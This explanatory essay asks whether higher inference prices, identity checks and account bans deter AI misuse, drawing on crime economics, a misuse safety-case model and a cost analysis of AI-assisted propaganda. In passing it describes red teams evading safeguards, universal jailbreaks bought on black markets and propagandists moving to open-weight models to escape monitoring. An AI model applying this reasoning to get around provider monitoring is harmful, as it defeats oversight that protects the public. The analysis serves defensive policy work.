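# Does raising the cost of running AI models deter dangerous misuse?

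## What does it mean to raise the cost of running a model?

Inference is running a trained AI model to get output from it, such as an answer or a piece of code. A developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, but inference adds a cost for every answer, because each one takes electricity and time on expensive chips. Some writers on AI policy expect this cost to keep dangerous users out. Someone who wants help with a computer break-in, a mass fraud or a weapon needs a capable model, and if capable models are expensive to run, people with little money or patience may not get far. How well this works depends on which cost rises and who pays it.

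Consumers usually pay a monthly subscription. Businesses and programmers pay by the token, the unit of text in which a model reads and writes, which OpenAI puts at about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges separate rates for the tokens the customer sends (input) and the tokens the model generates (output), with a discount for input it has stored from earlier requests.

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on general sale, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens on November 21, 2026, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's price list from the same day, *Flagship models*, shows the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI charged 10 cents and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, a small model, on September 27. At these rates, a 750-word answer costs about 4 cents from Fable and a twentieth of a cent from Luna, not counting the charge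 for the question.

Those are prices for use through an API, which lets customers' software use a model that stays on the provider's computers. The provider can watch what customers do, refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights"), and anyone can download them and run the model on their own or rented hardware. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis on how to describe potential attackers, that the developer can then neither monitor use nor take the model back. The developer also loses control of the price. On its page *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, the hosting company Doubleword offers an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for 9 cents per million input tokens and 18 cents per million output tokens. Doubleword set those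 prices, and another host could charge less.

### How the cost can rise

The most obvious way to raise the cost of running a model is for the provider to charge more, either for everything or for a better grade of service. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable up to 2.5 times faster. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its "Ultrafast" service on the GPT-6.2 models, and has announced that it will charge six times the standard rate from March 1, 2027. These premiums are for speed, not safety. Standard rates have recently fallen. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the cuts to customers' growing interest in price and to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI explained in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with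 GPT-5.6* that it wants each generation of models to do more work for less money. If high prices ever protected anyone from misuse, the protection was accidental, and a company that needs customers will not keep prices high to preserve it.

An answer can also become more expensive without a change in the listed rate. In late 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, this improved results on certain benchmarks by as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. The intermediate steps are billed as output tokens, although the customer may never see them. If a model generates 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 750-word answer, the answer costs 84 cents at Fable's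 rate instead of 4. Ryan Kidd's January 2025 essay *Scaling inference* put the cost of running OpenAI's o3 model at full strength at about $3,000 for a single task from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Engineers accepted such costs to get better answers, so here too any effect on misuse is a by-product.

People who run their own copies of open-weight models pay for the hardware. Zhang puts the price of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, at roughly $40,000 and the price of a dedicated cluster for modifying an open-weight model at $50,000 to $1 million. Renting is much cheaper for small jobs. The market for chips and cloud services sets these costs for a hospital and a fraud ring alike.

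Most deliberate safety measures add time, effort or risk rather than a charge. The general word is friction, which covers anything that makes an action more expensive, slower, harder or riskier without forbidding it. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic says some users must prove who they are before they can use certain capabilities, and gives preventing abuse as one reason. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Anthropic also redirects many biology and cybersecurity questions from Fable to weaker models when its filters flag them, and professionals whose work suffers can apply for verification to have the safeguards adjusted. If a provider closes a user's account, the user has to spend time opening another, perhaps under another name, with some risk of being found out.

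Some models are both more expensive and harder to get access to. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work, costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI lists it under "Trusted Access", which means that customers need approval before they can use it. The approval requirement surely prevents more misuse than the price does, because an extra $60 per million output tokens would not deter many of the people OpenAI is trying to keep away from the model.

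### What a higher cost can do

Deterrence means that an attacker gives up, or does less harm, because the expected cost has risen. For example, a bored student might think about having a model write a virus, then drop the idea because a good enough model costs $200 a month. Displacement means that the attacker switches to another tool, target, place or method. If a fraud crew loses its accounts with one company and carries on with an open-weight model, the company will see a success in its own records, but the victims may notice no difference.

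Screening sets a condition that honest users meet and malicious users tend not to. For example, a vaccine researcher will usually show a passport to get better answers about viruses. This would take a person planning an attack about the same few minutes, but that person, unlike the researcher, has good reason to fear being identified.

The effect of a higher price also depends on how many answers the attacker needs. High-volume misuse is harm that grows with the amount of model use. For example, a fraud operation that wants a million personal messages of 150 words each needs about 200 million output tokens, which cost about $8,000 at Fable's rate and $100 at Luna's. That difference would matter a good deal to an operation that makes a fraction of a cent on each message. Few-query misuse, such as getting help with a weapon, may need only hundreds or thousands of answers. A thousand answers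 of 750 words use about a million output tokens, which cost $40 from Fable. With ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every visible one, the bill would be $440, still less than many people spend on a phone. Doubling Fable's price would add about $8,000 to the fraud operation's bill and at most $440 to the weapon project's.

### Who the attackers are

Casual offenders act on impulse, curiosity or a grudge, with little skill and little money. Profit-seeking criminals will pay for AI as long as it earns them more than it costs. They don't need to be experts, because underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack takes, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Committed small groups, which here include individuals acting alone, want to do harm for its own sake or for a cause. States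 have intelligence services, laboratories and large budgets.

Zhang groups attackers by how much money they can spend, based on the cost of past operations in 2026 dollars. The lowest band, under $1,000, includes the 2010 stabbing of the British member of parliament Stephen Timms, which cost the attacker at most $75. In 2015, the researcher Oftedal analyzed forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000. The criminal group Conti's ransomware campaigns, which locked victims' computers for payment, fall in the band from $1 million to $10 million. States rank higher, as do a very few groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that spent about $69 million on its program to make the nerve agent sarin. Zhang warns that data at the top of the scale are sparse. The figures also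 show only what attackers spent, which may be well below what they would have spent if necessary.

People with more money to spend on misuse do not always have more time, so a barrier that stops one group may not stop another. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalized microbiology graduate with less than $1,000, a university laboratory and several months to spare. The other is a gang of five with at least $50,000 but only a week or less. A price in the thousands of dollars would stop the graduate but hardly inconvenience the gang. The graduate could wait two weeks for approval, while the same delay might well send the gang elsewhere.

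### The case for cost as a filter

Anton Leicht made the best-known version of the argument in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, published in early 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced o3. Leicht focused on the attackers who worried people most at the time: extortionists, terrorist groups and others with "limited resources and unlimited malicious intent". They would gladly use a cheap tool, such as an open-weight model on their own machine, but generally would not spend heavily on AI infrastructure. A cheap copy was nearly as good as an expensive one as long as a model's abilities came almost entirely from its training. Once the best results depended on heavy computation each time the model was used, a cheap copy would fall short, and the attacker would have to pay one of the few companies with enough chips. Leicht argued that those companies are fairly good at stopping users from talking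 a model out of its restrictions, have to worry about liability and regulation, and have strong commercial reasons not to supply criminals.

In this argument, the cost of running a model shuts out people who cannot pay and pushes those who can toward providers able to monitor them. The second effect could hold even if the cost is modest, provided that no supplier offers anything comparable without monitoring its users. Kidd applied the same reasoning to theft, arguing that a terrorist group that stole a leading model would still struggle to find the money or the hardware to get much output from it.

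At today's rates, the argument looks weak for simple questions and much stronger for long projects. Anthropic advertises that Fable can work for days and direct more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. If a thousand agents each generated a million tokens, the output alone would cost $40,000. Nearly all of the forty European plots cost less than $50,000. Spending more on a model can also improve results. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which larger token budgets were associated with higher success rates on hacking tasks. An attacker who needs that much work from a model, and has no other way to get it, might be priced out.

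Leicht expected the relief to be temporary, because costs would soon fall far enough for capable models to run outside the big providers again. Leicht worried about the laws that legislators might pass in the meantime. Opponents of regulation could cite expensive inference as a reason not to regulate misuse, and legislators might then write broad exemptions for open-source models into a statute meant to cover risks several years away. Leicht also worried that governments could easily monitor the best output if all of it had to pass through a few large clusters, and would be unlikely to give up that power once the reason for it had gone.

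Price may also be a poor filter for misuse. Someone who needs only a few dangerous answers can afford to spend heavily on each, so Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, thinks that the growing use of computation to produce each answer could raise some misuse risks. AI may be a small part of the budget for an attack that also needs equipment, materials and people. Attackers may not pay the listed price at all if they can steal an account or buy access from someone who has. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling five- to tenfold a year, so a price barrier may do little more than delay attackers. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, and an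 attacker willing to wait that long can avoid both the provider's prices and its checks. A general price rise also affects every student, hospital and small business that uses the model, which is why some proposals aim for costs that fall mainly on attackers.

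## When does a higher cost change an attacker's decision?

A higher cost stops an attack if it leaves the attacker better off doing something else. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this idea in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He argued that people commit an offense when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. In his theory, criminals can have the same motives as other people but choose differently because their benefits and costs differ.

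### The decision rule

Becker wrote the expected value of an offense as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). Y is the income from the offense, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U stands for how much the offender values a given sum. The formula has no separate terms for the cost of tools or the chance that an attack fails, so Y has to cover both. For an attacker who goes by averages, it helps to spell them out. The attack is worthwhile if:

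chance of success × gain > model cost + other costs + chance of conviction × punishment

A hypothetical fraud crew has a 20% chance of making $50,000, which is worth $10,000 on average. The crew expects to spend $500 on a model and $6,000 on everything else, including its own time. It also faces a 2% chance of a punishment it would pay $100,000 to avoid, which adds $2,000 to its expected costs. These costs total $8,500, so the crew comes out $1,500 ahead on average. The cost of the model would have to quadruple to $2,000 to wipe out that gain.

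A crew that expected to come out only $50 ahead would give up after a price rise of just over 10%. Economists call such a crew a marginal attacker because its expected gain barely exceeds its cost. A price rise deters attackers near the margin, so its effect depends more on how many of them there are than on how large the rise looks to an honest customer.

An attacker's decision also depends on the alternatives. If the first crew could make $1,200 from a different fraud that needs no AI, it would switch once the price of the model had risen by 60%, long before the original fraud became unprofitable. Becker allowed for this, citing evidence that offenders substitute one offense for another.

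Becker inferred that offenders, on balance, like risk. He based this on estimates from the 1960s for seven felonies, using data from US states, in which the number of offenses usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. Someone who likes risk would rather face a 2% chance of losing $100,000 than pay $2,000 for certain, so a bill for tokens should deter that person more than a punishment with the same average cost. Those felonies had little in common with computer crime, so I would not give the result much weight.

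Attackers weigh their costs against their own expected gain, so comparing those costs with the defender's can mislead. *Security Without Detection* (2025) describes a defense for internet-connected devices that makes attackers spend computing power, time and bandwidth. In one calculation the attack costs about $147, thousands of times what the defense costs, and the paper concludes that such a defense would deter attackers who value the target at less than $10,000. But a cost of $147 would hardly matter to someone with a 10% chance of winning $10,000, though it would put off someone with a 1% chance. The paper also excludes attacks that succeed in one shot and state attackers whose extra costs are close to zero. Raising the cost of running AI models has a similar weakness against misuse that takes only a few queries, since the attacker may finish before the cost has built up.

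### The model's share of the total

If the model accounts for a share s of the attack's total cost, and its price is multiplied by k while the attacker uses it as much as before, the model's part grows to sk of the old total and the other costs stay at 1 − s. The total cost is therefore multiplied by 1 − s + sk, or 1 + s(k − 1).

| Model's share of total cost | Price doubles | Price rises tenfold | Price rises a hundredfold |
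|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 1.01 | × 1.09 | × 1.99 |
| 10% | × 1.1 | × 1.9 | × 10.9 |
| 60% | × 1.6 | × 6.4 | × 60.4 |

A tenfold rise in the price of running a model adds only 9% to the cost of an attack if the model accounts for 1% of that cost, but multiplies the cost by 6.4 if the model accounts for 60%. An attacker who expects to gain one and a half times the attack's original cost would lose all of the profit after a price rise of about 83% if the model's share is 60%. If the share is 1%, the price would have to rise 51-fold.

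Calculating tokens' share of an attack's total cost should include the value of the attacker's time. If someone spends $400 on tokens and nothing else, tokens appear to make up 100% of the cost. But if the project also takes 300 hours that the person could have spent earning $20 an hour, the total is $6,400 and the share is about 6%. The share would be higher for someone with less valuable uses for that time. Shares differ widely between kinds of attack, so a price that makes one kind impractical may have little effect on another.

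The formula gives an upper limit, because attackers rarely keep using a model the same way after its price rises tenfold. They can give the easy parts to a smaller model, make fewer attempts or do some of the work themselves.

Raising the price of a model can deter only those attackers who need the model to make the attack worthwhile. Suppose the fraud crew, which expects to take in $10,000, could do the same job equally well without AI for a total of $9,500. The crew would still make $500 however expensive the model became. If the job would cost $12,000 without AI, a high enough model price would deter the crew.

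In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024) argue that AI makes cybercrime cheaper by reducing the skill it requires, and makes some attacks more effective, for example by producing more convincing scam emails. Both changes raise profits, so more people may take part and existing gangs may branch out. This is Becker's rule in reverse, and it suggests that a higher price could keep some newcomers out. However, Garg and Dev present no measurements to support their argument. They also suggest that when better defenses made cybercrime more expensive in the past, criminals organized and specialized, so a higher cost can also make criminals more efficient.

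### How much effort to spend

So far the attacker could only choose whether to attack, but most attackers can also choose how hard to try. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who race to find the same flaw in an AI system. The defender first decides how much to invest in finding flaws and in repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees those investments and then decides how hard to search.

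In this model, the attacker gives up completely once a unit of effort costs at least vr/(mμ), where v is the attacker's benefit for each unit of time that the flaw stays usable, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds flaws, m is how quickly the defender finds them, and μ is how quickly the defender repairs a break-in. A better AI model raises r. If it doubles r, the cost needed to stop the attacker also doubles, so a price that deterred misuse of last year's AI model may be too low for this year's.

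Below the threshold, a higher cost reduces effort much more than it reduces harm. Under Majumdar and Chavan's formulas, an attacker whose cost per unit of effort is 1% of the threshold has a 90% chance of breaking in. If that cost rises tenfold, to 10% of the threshold, the attacker cuts effort by 76%, but the chance of a break-in falls only to 68%. This is because the attacker first gives up the hours of searching that add the least to the chance of success.

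Majumdar and Chavan point out that an attacker may work harder to keep up when the defender gets better at finding flaws, although the chance of a break-in does not rise. The amount of malicious activity is therefore a poor measure of danger. Majumdar and Chavan also show that a defender may be right to stop short of full deterrence, because the last part can cost more than the losses it would prevent.

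### Attackers who run out of time

Majumdar and Chavan assume an attacker who knows the odds and has no limit on spending. A novice planning serious harm is more likely to run out of patience. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models that possibility. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to know whether its safeguards make this laborious enough. The paper defines a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

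The calculation begins with a time-cost curve, which gives a novice's chance of success for each amount of time they might spend. Experts estimate one curve for novices without the assistant and another for novices who use it with no safeguards. For example, six months of work might give a 1% chance of success without the assistant and a 5% chance with it.

The experts then estimate the willingness-to-pay distribution, meaning how many novices would give up after a month, how many after three months, and so on. The developer multiplies the chance of success for each length of time by the share of novices who would spend that long, and adds up the results. As time is continuous, the sum is an integral:

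risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the time-cost curve and f(t) is the willingness-to-pay distribution. The result is the expected damage per year.

Safeguards change the result by making harmful answers take longer to get. To measure the delay, the developer pays a red team to try to get around the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many answers each tester has obtained over time. When the safeguards would have banned a tester's account, the tester continues, but the developer adds the time a real user would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

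Suppose a novice makes three useful requests a day and so needs 30 days to make 90. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days, the novice reaches on day 70 the chance of success they would have had on day 30. A novice willing to spend only 50 days would stop before reaching it. To estimate the harm that the assistant adds, the developer shifts the whole curve of the chance of success over time in this way, recalculates the risk, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

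Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, and say that some of them are false but that a developer can err on the side of caution with all of them:

- Success takes at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards.
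- They aim for a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from more.

The authors call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and consider it useful mainly because they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make when a small number of requests can cause serious harm.

For the question of cost, the model's most important assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. In the model, safeguards make some people give up before they succeed, but they don't deter anyone from starting. People can see a price in advance, however, so a fuller model would let the number of attempts fall as the price rose.

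Clymer and colleagues count the attacker's time but not the cost of tokens. Money can replace time in their calculation without changing the form of the integral. The time-cost curve becomes the chance of success for each sum spent on the model, and the willingness-to-pay distribution becomes the sums that attackers are able and willing to spend. Three requests a day for six months come to about 540. At Fable's rate, 540 answers of 750 words cost about $240, assuming ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every visible one. A tenfold price rise would bring that to $2,400, which many people with less than $30,000 could afford. Safeguards that doubled the length of the project would add another six months. For a novice who asks questions and does the work by hand, time is the more serious barrier. Money would matter more if the novice needed AI agents to do days of work unaided.

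A price also adds the same amount to every request, while most of the work of evading safeguards may come at the start. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any question answered, each further answer takes little extra effort until the developer fixes the weakness. When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of such a jailbreak, using example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit because novices still needed time to use what they had learned. That delay would give the developer a chance to respond.

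Attackers can often spend money to save time. The imaginary developer in the paper buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice might conceivably spend, because a novice with cash could otherwise buy one instead of searching for it. A complete model would need to include both the time and the money each attacker can spend, since Zhang's patient graduate and hurried gang would give up at very different points.

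### Fewer attackers and less harm

The same integral shows why a drop in the number of attackers can be a poor guide to the drop in harm. In a hypothetical group of 100 would-be attackers, 60 are casual and would give up early, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. Another 30 are more persistent, with a 1% chance each, and the remaining 10 are committed, with a 10% chance each. The expected number of successes is 0.06 from the casual group, 0.30 from the persistent group and 1.00 from the committed group, or 1.36 in all.

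If a higher price deters all sixty casual attackers and nobody else, the number of attempts falls by 60%, but the expected number of successes falls only from 1.36 to 1.30, or about 4%. Deterring the persistent group as well would cut attempts by 90% and successes by 26%. A provider that counted only closed accounts or abandoned projects would therefore overestimate how much the price had reduced successful attacks.

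A small effect on the committed group would prevent more successful attacks. If the higher price made committed attackers use the model less, and their chance of success fell from 10% to 8%, the expected number of successes would fall by 0.20, more than three times the reduction from deterring every casual attacker.

These numbers are invented, and other numbers give casual attackers much more weight:

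| Situation | Expected successes before | After casual attackers give up | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.36 | 1.30 | 4% |
| AI raises the casual attackers' chance to 2% | 2.50 | 1.30 | 48% |
| There are 6,000 casual attackers instead of 60 | 7.30 | 1.30 | 82% |
| All 100 attackers have a 1% chance | 1.00 | 0.40 | 60% |

The second row describes what worries people about capable AI. If a model can make up for a lack of skill and persistence, casual attackers become dangerous, and a cost that deters them prevents a good deal of harm. The third row describes something like online fraud, where huge numbers of people can make an attempt and each extra batch of messages leads to more victims.

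The table treats every success as equally harmful. If the committed attackers in the original example did ten times as much damage per success as the others, deterring the casual group would reduce total damage by only about 0.6%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates the expected damage per year from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage per success. In the model, AI raised the risk through all four factors, and no single factor dominated. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

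If a price rise halves the first factor, the number of attackers, damage falls by half only if the attackers who leave were as active, capable and destructive as those who stay. Those who leave over a modest price rise are probably below average in all three respects. The number of attackers is also hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about a ransomware scenario, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Part of the reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and I think the useful finding is that all four factors matter.

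### Believers and bad judges of cost

All of this assumes that attackers weigh costs against gains. Some of the most worrying attackers would die for a cause, and others have only a vague idea of what an attack would involve.

Becker's rule also covers attackers motivated by ideology, because Becker defined the income from an offense as "monetary plus psychic". Suppose an extremist values a successful attack at $1 million and has a 1% chance of success. The attempt is then worth $10,000 to that person, even though it brings in no money. A more devoted extremist would value the attempt more, and at some point no realistic price for a model would outweigh that value. But an extremist with $900 and no way to raise more cannot pay a $2,000 bill, however much they value the attack.

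Caplan (2006), in *Terrorism*, separates three senses in which terrorists might be irrational: they may not respond to incentives, they may act against their narrow self-interest, or their beliefs may not fit the evidence. Caplan concludes that the typical sympathizer is close to the self-interested person of economic theory. Active terrorists arguably depart from both self-interest and accurate beliefs, and suicidal ones probably do. Caplan still considers deterrence a viable strategy. Someone who is selfless and badly informed can respond to incentives, for example by choosing the cheaper of two methods.

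Research on "sacred values", commitments that people refuse to trade for material benefits, gives more reason for doubt. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports brain scans of people in Barcelona who supported a radical Islamist group. Regions that earlier research had linked to calculating costs and consequences were less active when participants rated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values than when they rated it for other values. *What Sustains Wars* warns that material incentives or punishments could backfire with the most committed extremists, but also says that these extremists may make practical calculations too.

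The evidence is narrow. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review that covers this research, notes that the samples were chosen for their ideological extremity, which limits how far the results apply to anyone else. The participants were also stating how far they would go for a value, which is very different from choosing between a $200 subscription and a free model. A person who refuses to trade the cause for money may still compare prices when choosing tools.

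Attackers who misjudge their prospects can be harder or easier to deter than well-informed ones. Suppose success is worth $20,000 to an attacker, the true chance of success is 1%, and an attempt costs $2,000. A well-informed attacker would not try, because the attempt is worth only $200 on average. An attacker who believes the chance is 50% thinks the attempt is worth $10,000 and would go ahead even if the cost quadrupled. Such overconfidence makes attackers harder to deter, but most of their attempts fail anyway. Caplan suggests that mistaken beliefs leave more room for persuasion, so accurate information about how often such projects fail might deter people whom a higher cost would not. Other attackers overestimate the cost or the chance of being caught, and may give up when a well-informed attacker would not.

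Higher prices can reduce use even among people who do no calculation. Becker showed in a 1962 article that total demand for a good tends to fall when its price rises, even if consumers choose at random or stick to old habits (summarized in Peck, 2004). This is because people can no longer afford some of the combinations of goods they could have bought at the lower price (Langlois, 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker's argument still relied on rationality, because it assumed that consumers take prices as given.

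The effect of a higher price on AI misuse depends on how tight the attacker's budget is. Suppose people with $1,000 each spend a random part of it on tokens. If the price doubles, they buy half as many tokens on average. But if each person needs only $40 worth of answers and is determined to get them, they can all still afford the answers when the price doubles to $80. Researchers would have to measure how strongly real offenders respond to prices, and the theory gives no reason to expect a spammer and a bomb-maker to respond in the same way.

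## What would higher prices do to a propaganda operation?

Propaganda is one kind of misuse with real cost figures, because journalists have found out what some of its writers earn and how much they write. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses those figures to estimate when AI saves money in an influence operation, a covert attempt to sway opinion that usually relies on fake social media accounts. The paper's AI prices date from June 2023 and are out of date, but its method still works with today's prices and separates the cost of running an AI model from the cost of the people who use it.

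### The cost of a post

Musser considers short social media posts of about 40 tokens each. Without AI, people write all of them. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars.

The wage figures come from reporting on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, and on Cyber Front Z, a later group with apparent links to it. The Agency's job ads from 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. In 2022, Cyber Front Z offered an undercover reporter $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 20 to 25 comments an hour, while the Agency expected five or six tweets an hour. Musser drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges and got an average cost of $0.44 a post. The lowest possible cost from these ranges is $0.06 a post, and the highest is $1.91.

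With AI, a language model drafts the posts and a person checks them before they go out. This adds three quantities:

- α, the review speed-up, is how many times more drafts a person can request and check in an hour than they could write.
- p is the share of drafts that the operation can use, perhaps after a light edit.
- IC is the inference cost of one draft.

Checking a draft costs w/(αL), and the operation needs 1/p drafts for each usable post. AI is therefore cheaper than manual writing if:

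(w/(αL) + IC) ÷ p < w/L

The review speed-up was hard to estimate. Musser used a range of 2 to 10 times, based on studies of programmers with AI coding assistants, who may have little in common with propagandists. For inference, Musser used 0.06 to 2.4 cents a draft. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost 0.24 cents a draft at $60 per million tokens. The top of the range is ten times that, to cover propagandists who run a model themselves.

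On average, AI starts to save money when about 25% of its drafts are usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. Most of that threshold comes from the reviewer's time. If inference were free, the threshold would still average about 20%.

If 75% of drafts are usable, AI saves an average of more than $3 million on ten million posts, or over two-thirds of the cost of writing them. The 95% range is $430,000 to $9.4 million, mainly because wages and writing speeds are uncertain. Ten million posts is a realistic number for a government. Musser estimated from Twitter's partial disclosures for 2018 to 2021 that actors linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than that.

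### How far the price would have to rise

Suppose that a manual post costs the average $0.44, review is six times faster than writing, 75% of drafts are usable, and inference costs 1 cent a draft. Checking a draft costs 7.3 cents, so each draft costs 8.3 cents and each usable post about 11 cents. Manual writing becomes cheaper only when the inference cost of a draft exceeds:

(w/L) × (p − 1/α) = $0.44 × (0.75 − 0.167) = $0.257

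That is about 26 times the original cent. For a 40-token draft, it corresponds to a price of roughly $6,400 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 and GPT-6 Luna 50 cents, so the required increase is now much larger:

| Price of inference | Cost per draft | Cost per usable post | Increase needed before manual writing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musser's rounded 2023 figure | 1 cent | 11.1 cents | 26-fold |
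| GPT-4 in 2023 | 0.24 cents | 10.1 cents | 107-fold |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.16 cents | 10.0 cents | 160-fold |
| Fable 5.2 with ten hidden reasoning tokens per visible token | 1.76 cents | 12.1 cents | 15-fold |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.002 cents | 9.8 cents | 12,800-fold |

The table uses Musser's wage figures and omits the charge for input. If each request includes 500 tokens of instructions and context, Fable's cost per draft rises by 0.4 cents, and the price increase needed falls from 160-fold to 46-fold. Including the cost of hidden reasoning as well lowers it to 12-fold. No provider is likely to raise its prices even 12-fold to discourage propaganda.

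A usable post costs almost the same with Fable as with Luna, even though Fable's output price is 80 times higher, because at these prices nearly all the money goes to the reviewer. In the simplest case, doubling Fable's price would add about 2% to the cost of a post.

Operations with the cheapest labor would give up AI first. An operation whose manual posts cost 6 cents each would do so once an AI draft cost about 3.3 cents, roughly 20 times Fable's price. If manual posts cost $1.91 each, Fable's price could rise almost 700-fold before the operation gave up AI.

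Crossing the threshold would not end the propaganda either, because the staff would go back to writing posts themselves, as they did before language models. Musser assumes a fixed number of posts, but a higher price could reduce that number. In the 1-cent example, a budget of $1 million buys 9 million posts with AI and 2.3 million without. If inference became ten times more expensive, the same budget would buy 4.3 million. But at Fable's rate, a tenfold increase would only reduce the number from 10 million to 8.4 million.

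### Bans work like a price rise

A provider can also look for propaganda and close the accounts that produce it. Musser assumes a fixed chance λ that the provider detects misuse in any one draft. Each detection imposes a penalty P on the operation, which is the cost of the half hour to two hours a worker needs to get a new account and resume. The average penalty is $6.84, and Musser suggests this may be generous.

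Detection therefore adds an average of λP to the cost of each draft, or 6.8 cents at a detection rate of 1%. To add that much by raising prices, Anthropic would have to charge about 44 times its current rate for Fable. The ban costs honest customers nothing unless the provider closes their accounts by mistake.

Below a detection rate of about 0.1% per draft, monitoring has little effect on the operation's costs. Between 0.1% and 1%, the effect becomes noticeable. At 10%, under nearly all of Musser's assumptions, AI no longer saves money and the operation returns to manual writing. If 75% of drafts are usable, the average detection rate needed to eliminate the savings is 4%, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 12%. In the 1-cent example it is 3.6%, so the operation would lose an account after about 28 drafts and would have only 21 usable posts from it.

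A subscription fee can make bans more expensive. Musser imagines a propagandist choosing between two versions of ChatGPT, a free one with 85% usable output and a $20-a-month one with 100%. These percentages are only illustrative, and Musser notes that the better model would have refused many requests. If OpenAI bans the propagandist at least once a month, each ban on the paid version costs another $20 because the propagandist has to subscribe again. The free version becomes the better choice once the detection rate exceeds 0.09% per draft, or about one ban for every 1,100 drafts. At that rate, the fee works out to less than 2 cents a post. This is enough to make the propagandist switch to the slightly worse model, but not to stop posting.

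### When a free model is almost as good

Propagandists can avoid bans altogether by downloading an open-weight model. Suppose a share p₁ of the monitored model's drafts are usable, and a smaller share p₂ of the open-weight model's. If inference costs the same for both, the monitored model remains the cheaper choice only while:

λP < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The right-hand side is the cost of the extra drafts that the worse model requires. If the open-weight model works 90% as well, that cost is about 0.9 cents a draft in the 1-cent example. Once the expected penalty exceeds this amount, the propagandist switches to the open-weight model, and even perfect detection adds no further cost. Musser estimates that monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts if more than half of each model's drafts are usable. If the only alternative were manual writing, monitoring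 could add up to about $3.5 million.

Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for the case where 70% of the open-weight model's drafts are usable, compared with 75% of the monitored model's. But the formula gives about $80,000 with the values used here, so the lower ceiling is more reliable.

The same limit applies to prices. Suppose that 75% of Fable's drafts are usable, and that an open-weight model works 90% as well and costs 18 cents per million output tokens, the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash. Fable's price could rise only about fivefold, rather than 160-fold, before the open-weight model became cheaper. By then the price rise would have added about 9% to the cost of a post, or $87,000 for ten million posts, and further increases would add nothing because the operation could switch to the open-weight model.

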